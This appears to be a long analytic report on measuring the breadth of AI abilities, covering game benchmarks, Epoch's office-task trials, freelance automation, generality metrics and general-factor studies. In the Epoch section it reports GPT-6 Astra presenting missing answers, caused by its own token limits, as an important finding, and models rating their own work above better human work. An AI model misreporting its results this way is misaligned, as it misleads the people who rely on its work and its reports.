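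A developer could do much the same with interactive games, and scores rose fast enough to make that plausible. But memorising the public games would not have been enough. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying people's moves, and it would be useless on a private game. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build software around a model to help it with three public games, then tried the software on the rest. One version raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

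Training on thousands of varied games might teach habits that carry over to other tasks, such as testing one key at a time or writing down a rule as soon as it becomes clear. ARC Prize observed habits of this kind in Astra, which invented a compact notation for objects, rules and plans in each game. Even a model that learned such habits by training specifically for ARC-AGI-3 would have become more capable. The practical question is then how widely the habits apply.

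Scores on the older ARC tests give some reason to doubt that success on one test shows general ability. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, which uses static puzzles, but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In November, Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% and 2.6% on the same two tests. Both models were good at one kind of abstract puzzle and poor at the next, though memory limits in the standard setup probably explain part of the difference. If GPT-6 Astra's ability is equally narrow, it should also struggle with the next unfamiliar format. ARC Prize does not call Astra's result AGI, because the ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and definite endings, and much of the real world does not.

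### Earthborne Rangers and Slay the Spire

Earthborne Rangers is a board game about exploring a wilderness, played almost entirely with cards. Epoch AI chose it because it is obscure, needs little spatial reasoning, and rewards both long-term strategy and careful play from turn to turn. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played the opening segment up to 30 times. A person takes two to four hours to play this segment. The models had the rulebook, a card database and a map. Epoch AI told them to maximise their scores in the last fifth of the games and encouraged them to take notes.

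None of the models improved. They probably started out better than many inexperienced people would, since Epoch guesses that a newcomer would complete between 0 and 8 of the 21 objectives. But they stayed far below the expert score of 20, which is based on one experienced player's account of a single game.

The models' main weakness was handling fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck; the game's day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to fatigue and a player making random moves loses 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1. They often chased objectives without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles that cause fatigue.

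The models also explored too little. A player builds a new deck before each game, and the best deck may be able to score twice as much as the worst. The models had 24 practice games to try the 32 broad types of deck, but they mostly reused a few. Opus 4.8 tried far fewer decks than the older Opus 4.1. A written strategy guide helped the models complete only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, though a more detailed guide that Epoch wrote later helped more.

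Epoch concluded that models remained fairly limited by their training distributions. The flat scores support this, but no group of newcomers played the same series, so the study can't show how much faster people learn. Epoch was still collecting better human data when the study was published.

Months later, in an October update, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, which Epoch then banned. Finding such a card is good play, but a score that depends on it is weak evidence of skill at the rest of the game. Epoch also found that since Astra's release, frontier models have averaged above the median person and occasionally matched top players. This doesn't necessarily mean that models now learn during a series, because the previous year's smaller gains had come entirely from better play at the start.

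Slay the Spire, a deck-building video game, is popular and almost a decade old, so the training data probably contain a great deal of advice about it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from barely winning to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. To see how much of this success depended on prior knowledge, Epoch's researchers also tested models on the sequel, which came out this year.

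| Player | Original, hardest setting | Sequel, hardest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Top human players (estimated) | 85% | about 95% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 17% | 35% |

Astra and the human players both win more often at the sequel because its hardest setting is easier. Whether the less familiar game particularly hurt Astra depends on how the gains are measured. Astra's win rate rose by 18 percentage points and the people's by about 10, which might suggest that it didn't. But the people's odds of winning rose by a factor of about 3.4 and Astra's by 2.6, which suggests that it did. The human players had also had time to practise the sequel. The results show that Astra can play a newer game reasonably well and that expert players are much better, but they don't show whose skill carries over more fully.

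### Epoch's own work

Most of these games have precise rules and an automatic score. Epoch also gave models work that its employees do. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart write that each model had its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

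Epoch graded the models' work against the requirements it would apply to an employee's. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65%, and a person who submitted work of that quality would have had to revise it or start again.

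In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a new round, again with six models and grading by hand. No model met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's combined index of benchmark scores. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

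Most of the faults were failures of judgement. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still put too much into a chart. An Epoch designer's version was clean and simple. In the November research tasks, models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, so asking them to check their own work would not have caught all of these faults.

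Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and removing tasks that models have mastered lowers the average score. A score of 100% is also the standard for finished work, which employees can ask questions and revise drafts to meet, while the October models had only one attempt. The 11 tasks all came from one research organisation and are a small sample of office work. The contrast within the sample is still informative, because the leading models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks such as designing an experiment, even though the same jobs involved both.

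### Freelancers and researchers

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work, including architecture, animation, audio and web applications. Human judges compare a model's result for a real freelance project with one from a paid professional, and count the project as automated if the model's result is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system automated 2.5% of projects when the index began. Later scores were 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newer models had better supporting software, so not all of the improvement came from the models.

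The index measures a specialist gap in which the specialists are people. Each project compares the model with a different specialist, so an 84% failure rate doesn't by itself show a lack of generality. The architect who beats the model at a building plan would probably lose to it at data analysis. Comparing breadth would require giving the whole collection to individual freelancers and counting how many projects each could complete to a professional standard. Most would probably manage only a small share.

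*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) has a similar problem. It describes an Epoch test in which models try to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper they have not seen. The technique in this round trains a model on lessons from its own mistakes. The best attempts achieved 15% of the technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This is strong evidence that the models could not match that piece of research. But the researchers behind it are specialists, and choosing a published success leaves out people who worked on similar problems and found nothing, so most human researchers might not reach 15% either.

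### Specialised programs for ARC puzzles

Specialised systems easily beat general-purpose language models at chess, but on the static ARC puzzles the general-purpose models have outperformed programs that teams spent years building specifically for the puzzles. The winner of a 2020 contest on the first ARC benchmark solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best entry reached 53.5%, with a neural network that continued training during the test. In the 2025 contest on the harder ARC-AGI-2, a team from Nvidia won with 24%, using a small model of four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and many generated practice puzzles.

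ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 98.5% on the first benchmark and 95.8% on the second. This general model now far outscores the specialist models that developers built for these tasks.

Smaller general models, however, scored well below the previous year's specialised program on ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, released in July 2026, scored 10.3%, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 1.9% in October. The contest used different private puzzles from those given to the general models, so small differences in score mean little, but these are large. Specialisation evidently still helps when a model is small, and the largest models win with far greater resources and possibly a lot of ARC practice of their own.

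The reversal may also depend on the limits of the early ARC programs. They could search quickly, as Stockfish does, but only among operations that a programmer had thought of, and each new puzzle might need a different one. A general model's wide knowledge is more useful on these puzzles than in chess, where the rules never change and a language model has no equivalent of Stockfish's search and evaluation.

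### Distance from training and clear feedback

By November, the best models had almost perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of strange puzzle games with no instructions, but they still could not produce a research report that Epoch would accept without changes. If distance from the training focus were the main influence on performance, the order would be nearly the reverse, with models doing best at office work and worst at ARC-AGI-3.

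Whether a task provides clear feedback fits the results better. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that current reasoning models can take over the work in a field when they know enough about it and get exact feedback on whether an answer is right. A puzzle game shows when a level is complete, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. There is no such signal for a cluttered chart or a badly designed experiment. The July results from Earthborne Rangers are an exception, because the models had the full rules and a numerical score and still didn't improve.

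Clear feedback also makes a task easy to train on, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Developers can generate a million puzzle games and reward every win, but judging a million research reports would take experts or a very reliable automatic grader. A high score on a supposedly unfamiliar task may mean that developers have started training on it since the test appeared. Only OpenAI knows whether this happened with GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3.

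The human comparisons leave a similar uncertainty. The people were newcomers in ARC-AGI-3, among the best players in Slay the Spire, and professionals in different trades in the freelance projects. None of the studies tested the same people on both practised and unpractised tasks, which a direct measurement of the generality gap would require. Researchers could make part of that measurement at modest cost by having a few dozen newcomers play the same ten games of Earthborne Rangers as the models, with the same rulebook and instruction to save their best play for the end.

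## How can breadth be turned into a number?

The simplest way to turn scores on many tasks into one measure of breadth is to average them. But an average depends heavily on which tasks the evaluator chose, and it hides how uneven the scores are. Suppose one model scores 90 on programming tasks and 30 on drawing tasks, while another scores 60 on both. The second model averages 60 on any mix of these tasks. The first averages 78 on a test with eight programming tasks and two drawing tasks, but 42 on a test with two programming tasks and eight drawing tasks. With five of each, both models average 60, even though the first scores half as high as the second on drawing.

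Averaging also treats a point on one test the same as a point on another, as Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) note in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*. Putting every score on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't solve this, because a gain of 0.05 in law may be a much bigger or smaller improvement than a gain of 0.05 in mathematics (Reynolds, 2026, *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*).

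An average score can also stay steady while scores on individual questions change a lot. Reynolds describes an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions, covering 32 combinations of model and benchmark. The average score typically changed by less than one percentage point, but the score on an individual question typically changed by nearly seven. Gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others.

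*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model one capability number and finds that it predicts most benchmark scores well. That number measures overall strength rather than breadth, so two models with the same number may be good at different things.

### Every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoid choosing tasks by including every task that a computer could set. They treat a task as an environment, which receives an agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up on two coins and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, and whatever tosses the coins is the environment. Their measure is:

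Universal intelligence of agent π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward can't exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.

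Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent should follow Occam's razor, which means preferring the simplest explanation that fits what it has seen. They give simple environments more weight to reward agents that do this. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low on this measure. It gets a high reward in one environment, chess, but that environment has a tiny weight because it takes many bits to describe. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very basic learning program. The program keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed, and it usually repeats whichever action has brought the most reward. It would be very bad at chess, but it scores higher than Deep Blue because it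 gets some reward in a huge number of environments.

The basic program still misses some easy patterns. One environment rewards the agent for alternating between "up" and "down". The program can't learn this, because its table doesn't link each action to the one before. A version with a slightly longer memory can, and it generally scores higher.

This ordering seems sensible, but nobody can calculate the exact scores. Like Chollet's measure of learning efficiency, the formula depends on the shortest possible programs, and no general procedure finds them. A computer can only get closer and closer to the exact value, so *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) proposes a practical substitute.

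The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter argue that this matters little because switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits. But program length is an exponent in their formula, so an extra 20 bits would divide an environment's weight by about a million. A language with a very short command for chess could also give chess so much weight that Deep Blue would score as quite intelligent.

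Even an exact score might not match what most people mean by breadth. Writing to a landlord and planning a week in Portugal involve people and places that would take an enormous program to simulate, so each task, like chess, would add almost nothing to the score. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score especially high compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the senses.

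### Success against difficulty

A more practical approach is to look at which tasks a system fails. In an example from Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, an ordinary pocket calculator counts as general for multiplication because it fails only at hard problems, where the numbers are too long for it to handle. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers would not count as general, because it would also fail at easy problems.

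They first considered measuring how much a system's results vary from task to task. When each task is scored only as a pass or a fail, this adds nothing to the pass rate, because the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of tasks passed. Any two systems that pass 60% of the tasks have a variance of 0.24, whichever tasks they pass. The researchers therefore included task difficulty in the measure and applied it to two collections of video games.

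Hernández-Orallo published a fuller version with a larger group in 2021. It plots the share of tasks a system completes, ψ(h), against their difficulty, h. Two numbers then describe the curve:

Capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Spread = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − capability²)

Capability is the area under the curve. Spread is zero if the system completes every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, and it grows as the system fails easier tasks and completes harder ones. Generality is 1 divided by the spread. To compare tests with different ranges of difficulty, an evaluator can also put it on a scale from −1 to 1:

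Normalised generality = 1 − spread² / (capability × (q − capability))

Here q is the highest difficulty tested. The table shows three invented systems on a test with difficulties from 0 to 10.

| System | Tasks completed | Capability | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | all up to difficulty 3, none above | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Patchy | 60% at every difficulty | 6 | 4.9 | 0 |
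| Upside-down | only those above difficulty 8 | 2 | 5.7 | −1 |

The modest system is half as capable as the patchy one but as general as a system can be. A weak system can therefore be more general than a strong one. The 2021 group found something similar with letter-series puzzles, in which the solver continues a sequence of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions solved some difficult series but missed easy ones with other patterns. They were highly capable but less general than most of the 48 people who took the test.

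The curve ignores subject matter, which is a weakness. A system that does every task in half of all fields and none in the rest has the same flat curve at 50% as a system that does half the tasks in every field. The omission is partly deliberate, because the boundaries between fields are arbitrary. But the difference matters a great deal to someone who needs help in one field.

The formula also has to be the right one. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, credit the 2021 work for their version, but they calculate spread around the average difficulty of the tasks a system completes:

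Spread² = ∫ (h − average difficulty)² ψ(h) dh

This gives spreads of 1.5 for the modest system, 7.1 for the patchy one and 0.8 for the upside-down one. The upside-down system ranks as the most general even though it fails every easy task. A system that completed everything up to difficulty 10 would have a spread of 9.1 and rank as the least general, which is clearly wrong.

### Tasks as a random sample

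The main proposal in *On the Measure of a Model* doesn't depend on that formula. Dhar and colleagues argue that evaluators should stop trying to measure intelligence, a concept with no agreed definition, and measure performance across many tasks directly. They draw on multitask learning, a branch of machine learning that trains one model on several tasks at once. They define generality as:

Generality of model M = average of f(t), with tasks t drawn from Q

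Here f(t) is the model's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is a probability distribution over the tasks. The measure is still an average, so it hides uneven performance across tasks, which is why they also want to report the spread of scores. Whoever specifies Q also chooses the tasks.

They illustrate their view with three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises performance across all three sports and succeeds. The second optimises only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third tries to model a general "athletic intelligence" and also fails. The example doesn't show that the first approach handles the unexpected better, because the first engineer knew about polo from the start.

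Their mathematical argument concerns how far a measured score could be from the true average over Q. They conclude that with n tasks and m examples of each, the possible error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nm). This would make testing on many tasks very efficient. But their own derivation arrives at a different rate:

Possible error ∝ 1/√m + 1/√n

They then replace this sum with 1/√(nm) without justifying the change. For 25 tasks with 10,000 examples each, ignoring constants and logarithms, the sum is 0.21 and the replacement is 0.002. The larger figure is more believable, because even knowing exactly how well a model does on 25 tasks leaves a lot of uncertainty about all the others.

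Both versions assume that evaluators draw the tasks independently and at random from Q. Benchmark designers rarely do this. They usually pick tasks that are easy to score and that current models do poorly on, and several tasks in a set may test nearly the same skill. Nobody has a list of all tasks to sample from, either. The bound therefore doesn't apply to most published scores.

Random sampling could answer a narrower question, such as how well a model handles one company's work. If the company records every request its staff make to the model, it could draw a few hundred at random and grade the answers. The average grade would be a fair estimate as long as the work didn't change.

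### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed by analysing a century of test results. A total score of 100 means AGI, and each ability contributes at most 10 points. This limit stops a model from making up for weaknesses elsewhere with superhuman mathematics.

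| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each ability is divided into smaller tests that a person can grade. To test memory storage, for example, someone might ask the model to recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage. In reasoning, it got full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people know, half marks for discovering rules, and none for adaptation. One example of an adaptation test is a card-sorting task in which the player has to infer an unstated rule from feedback.

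The scores are too old to judge the models of late 2026, but they show how uneven GPT-5's abilities were. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that developers can use a model's strength in one area to hide its weakness in another. For instance, a model that can't form lasting memories can reread a very long record of earlier work, but this takes a lot of computation and stops working well when a task takes days or weeks.

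The points within each ability are hard to justify. Transcribing speech is worth 4 points and planning is worth 1, although planning matters more in most jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their weights are one choice among many and that the total could mislead. A system could score 90 with no long-term memory storage, which would severely limit what it can do. They recommend publishing the ten separate scores alongside the total.

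### Means that penalise weak areas

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that adding up the points lets strength in one area compensate for complete failure in another. Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a family of means:

Mean with exponent p = (average of s^p)^(1/p)

In the generalized mean, s is the score in each domain. When p is 1, the result is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. When p is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which divides n by the sum of 1/s. Lowering p gives the weakest scores more weight, and as p approaches −∞, only the lowest score counts.

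Suppose one system scores 0.9 in half of its domains and 0.1 in the rest, and another scores 0.5 in all of them.

| Mean | Calculation for the uneven system | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Geometric | √(0.9 × 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Harmonic | 2 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.1) | 0.18 | 0.5 |

Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1 to avoid picking a single one. This gives about 0.32 for the uneven system and 0.5 for the even one. The results below for the two GPT models use slightly different figures, which give GPT-5 a total of 58.

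| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Fourati's combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean would ordinarily be zero. Fourati gets 16 by replacing zeros with one millionth of a full score, to keep the calculation from breaking down. GPT-5's result depends heavily on that number. Replacing zeros with a thousandth would raise its geometric mean to about 31 and its combined score to about 29. Using a hundredth, which seems a reasonable margin of error for tests graded by hand, would raise them to about 39 and 36.

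A modest improvement in the weakest area has an even larger effect. If GPT-5 scored 30% for memory storage instead of zero, its arithmetic mean would rise only from 58 to 61, but its combined score would rise from 24 to about 55. Fourati considers this a strength, since a system without lasting memory can't do many kinds of work. But it also means that fixing one problem can raise the score far more than improving everything else.

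The results also depend on how finely the evaluator divides the abilities. When Fourati uses geometric means within each ability, GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 19%, or to 5% if all five tests count equally. The score falls because GPT-5 got zero on the adaptation test, which is worth one point out of 100. Merging that test with the one on discovering rules would remove the zero and most of the drop.

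The assumption that one total failure rules out general intelligence doesn't always hold for people. A blind adult might score zero for visual processing and full marks for everything else, and hardly anyone would conclude that this person lacks general intelligence. Their AGI score would be 90, but their geometric mean would be only 25 and their combined score about 38.

Fourati offers outside evidence for the stricter measure. GPT-5 scores 24 on that measure and 58 by the arithmetic mean, and the 24 is closer to its ARC-AGI-2 scores, which were about 18% for the Pro version and 10% at the high setting. GPT-4 scores 7 on the stricter measure, close to its 6% on a set of hard reasoning problems. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no common scale, and scores on an easier set of puzzles would have matched the arithmetic mean instead.

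The appropriate mean depends on how people will use the system. An office that can send its drawing work elsewhere loses little if a model can't draw, so strengths can reasonably offset weaknesses. A system that has to complete a long project alone may be only as useful as its weakest necessary skill. Some failures are unacceptable whatever else the system does well. Reynolds's example is a legal memo with an untraceable citation, which skill at mathematics can't make up for. Fourati recommends publishing the arithmetic mean alongside the combined score and accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

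### Choices that no formula removes

Evaluators still have to decide which tasks to include. Burnell and colleagues, who propose keeping the scores separate, also list ten abilities, but theirs include attention and awareness of one's own thinking. They leave out speed and would measure it separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Removing speed from the AGI score would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 60%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses only five domains, drawn from the same psychological theory as the AGI score, and rates a system 0, 0.5 or 1 in each.

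The weight given to each ability can greatly affect the overall score. GPT-5 earned 36 of the 40 points (90%) for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, and 21 of the 60 points (35%) for the other six abilities. Its overall score could therefore fall almost anywhere between 35% and 90%, depending on how much weight the first four abilities received.

Even with equal weights, components that vary by different amounts can have unequal influence on the total, as Reynolds explains. If every current model scored between 95 and 97 for reading and between 10 and 90 for vision, vision would almost completely determine the ranking.

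The difficulty-curve metric doesn't need weights for separate abilities, but it does need a unit of difficulty. One option is the time a task takes a skilled person. Suppose a system completes every task that takes up to 64 minutes and half of those that take between 64 and 1,024 minutes. If difficulty is measured in minutes, the system's normalised generality is about 0.12. If each doubling of the time counts as one step of difficulty, the same results give 0.75. Neither unit is obviously wrong. Long tasks take up most of the scale when difficulty is counted in minutes, while counting doublings gives a larger share to the short tasks, which the system always completes.

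Finally, evaluators have to choose which people to compare a system with. Burnell and colleagues treat scoring above the human median in all ten faculties as a milestone. This standard is strict because a system's weakest faculty determines whether it passes. Half of the people sampled score above the median in any one faculty, but if the faculties were unrelated, only about one in 1,024 would do so in all ten. The real share is higher because people who are good at one kind of mental test tend to be good at others, but most people would still miss the milestone.

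*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human ability as the standard for generality, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. It favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. That would avoid some of the problems with averages, but evaluators would still have to choose the new tasks.

Even those who accept human ability as the standard need to know how people score against it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every tested area, rather than someone with a college degree. Many well-educated adults would presumably score lower. The published table covers two models and no people, so readers can't tell from it whether a typical graduate would score 95% or 75%, or how much that person's scores would vary across the ten areas.

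## Do AI abilities rise and fall together?

Psychologists avoid some of the arbitrariness of hand-picked weights by giving many people the same tests and measuring which scores correlate. People who do well on one mental test usually do well on others, as Charles Spearman reported in 1904. A single number, called the general factor or g, can therefore summarize much of how people differ, and it typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in a set of test scores.

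The factor describes the pattern in the scores but doesn't explain what causes it. Spearman thought it reflected a kind of mental energy, but the same pattern would appear if each test drew on many separate abilities and the tests had some of those abilities in common. For AI, the question is whether a model that scores higher than other models in mathematics usually scores higher in programming and general knowledge too.

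### Finding a general factor in a table of scores

Suppose four models take three tests. The scores are invented.

| Model | Reading | Maths | Coding | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 20 | −2.3 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 40 | −0.3 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 80 | 0.8 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 60 | 1.8 |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when models that score high on one test tend to score high on the other. Here, the correlation is 0.8 between reading and either maths or coding, and 0.4 between maths and coding.

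Principal component analysis first rescales each test to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so the total variance of the three tests is 3. It then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, using weights whose squares add up to 1. Here the weights are 0.64 for reading and 0.54 for each of the other two tests. The resulting sum, shown in the last column, is the first component. It has a variance of 2.35, or 78% of the total, and can serve as a general factor because all its weights are positive.

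The second component, the difference between maths and coding, accounts for another 20%. It separates C, which is better at coding, from B and D, which are better at maths.

If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, and there are K tests, the first component's share is simple to calculate:

Share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

Four tests that all correlate at 0.9 give a share of 92.5%. Four unrelated tests give 25%, provided that many models take them.

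### How strong the factor is in language models

Language models show a strong general factor on most published sets of benchmarks. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounts for about 66% of the variation across 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and concludes that many of those benchmarks measure the same thing. An earlier study of 29 models found weaker correlations, averaging 0.56 according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). These studies used different models, tests and methods, so the percentages don't form a trend.

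Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked directly for a trend, using data on 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Nineteen of the models had scores on all five core benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The first component accounted for 90% of the variation among those 19.

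That figure is much higher than the human one, but the two aren't comparable. In a group of children aged 5 to 15, reading and long jump would correlate strongly because older children are better at both. Newer models are likewise better at almost everything. When Krakauer removed each benchmark's average improvement over time, the first component's share of the variance fell to 77%. All ten correlations stayed positive, so newer models beating older ones doesn't fully explain the factor.

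Krakauer then divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks, leaving out GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that companies first took the same approach, using larger models and more data, and then began to specialise in areas such as step-by-step reasoning and code. On this view, AI is becoming more varied instead of converging on a single general ability.

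### Whether the factor really weakened

The fall from 92% to 64% is not good evidence of specialisation, because the lower figure comes from only four models. Four unrelated tests taken by four models would by chance produce a first component explaining about 60% of the variance. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for a statistical test and treats the second factor that seems to appear in this period as suggestive.

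A better-supported comparison uses all five benchmarks and seven models in each of the two middle periods. The first component's share of the variance falls from 92% to 77%, which corresponds to the average correlation between pairs of benchmarks falling from about 0.9 to 0.7. But with seven models, a single correlation of 0.7 has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.95. Averaging the ten correlations reduces this uncertainty only a little, since they all come from the same seven models.

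Krakauer argues that general progress can't explain this fall, because the models within each period came out only a few months apart. But the earlier period lasted 13 months and the later one about six. A longer period contains more progress, which strengthens the first component. Removing progress from the full data had lowered that component from 90% to 77%, almost as much as this fall. The choice of periods might therefore explain part of the fall.

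Ceiling effects could also weaken the correlations. Once most models score above 90% on a benchmark, the differences between them are small and largely noise, so they can't correlate strongly with scores on other benchmarks. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between these two periods.

Missing scores are another problem. Only 246 of the 546 model-benchmark pairs have a score, and the gaps aren't random, because developers stop reporting scores on old benchmarks as new ones appear. The two strongest models with complete data are o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, which are far behind the models of late 2026.

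The 39 models also come from a few companies, with 11 from Anthropic and 10 from OpenAI. Models from one company often share training methods and data. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have been better at software, relative to other models, than their overall results would suggest. The 11 Claude models are therefore more like repeated measurements of one company's choices than independent systems, and counting them as independent makes the results look more certain than they are.

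Other results in the same study suggest that the factor is stable. When Krakauer added models one at a time in order of release, the first component always explained at least 90% of the variance in scores on four benchmarks, and it explained 93% once all the models were included. Krakauer also shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times to see how large a component could arise by chance. In all seven analyses, the first component was larger than chance would explain and the second was not.

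The study also describes a "great rotation", in which the general factor shifted towards knowledge and away from programming as models began to use tools for procedural work. The factor's weights rotated by 6.4 degrees when one model, DeepSeek V3, entered the data, which left them nearly identical to what they were before. Removing that model from the full data rotates the weights by 5.6 degrees. The data don't include a comparison of models with and without tools, so they can't show that tools caused the change.

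### Trade-offs after removing the factor

Krakauer's other argument for specialisation is based on the correlations that remain after subtracting the first component from the scores. Seven of the ten correlations among the five benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24. School mathematics and graduate science had the most negative correlation, at −0.80. Krakauer takes this as a sign that models gain in one area at the expense of another.

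But the subtraction produces negative correlations by itself. Each model's remaining scores must cancel out, so a model that is above its expected level on one test must be below it on another. With five tests that have equal weights and equal leftover variation, the average correlation must be −1/4, which is almost exactly the reported −0.24. In the invented table above, no model became worse at anything, but the subtraction changes the correlation between maths and coding from 0.4 to −0.93.

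The subtraction doesn't determine which pairs of tests stay positively correlated, so those pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate science (0.59), and school mathematics with programming (0.53). Krakauer describes the first pair as reasoning and the second as execution, but the first could equally be hard tests and the second easy ones. As a weak model improves, its scores rise mostly on easy tests at first and on hard ones later, which would produce the same two groups even if no model had specialised.

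### Whether the ablest systems are the most general

If the factor weakened as models improved, that would have a precedent in human testing. Spearman found that the average correlation between tests was 0.78 in a low-ability group and 0.47 in a normal one. Psychologists call this pattern Spearman's law of diminishing returns. One proposed explanation is that a deficit in some central process limits everything a person does, while people without it can vary more from skill to skill.

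Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether the law holds for AI. One experiment used the results of a 2015 competition in which programs played many different video games. The other used very simple programs acting in small artificial worlds, each governed by a basic rule. The law did not appear in either experiment, and the results did not clearly support the reverse, that correlations strengthen as systems become more able. Both experiments predate current language models, so they show only that the human pattern isn't inevitable for machines.

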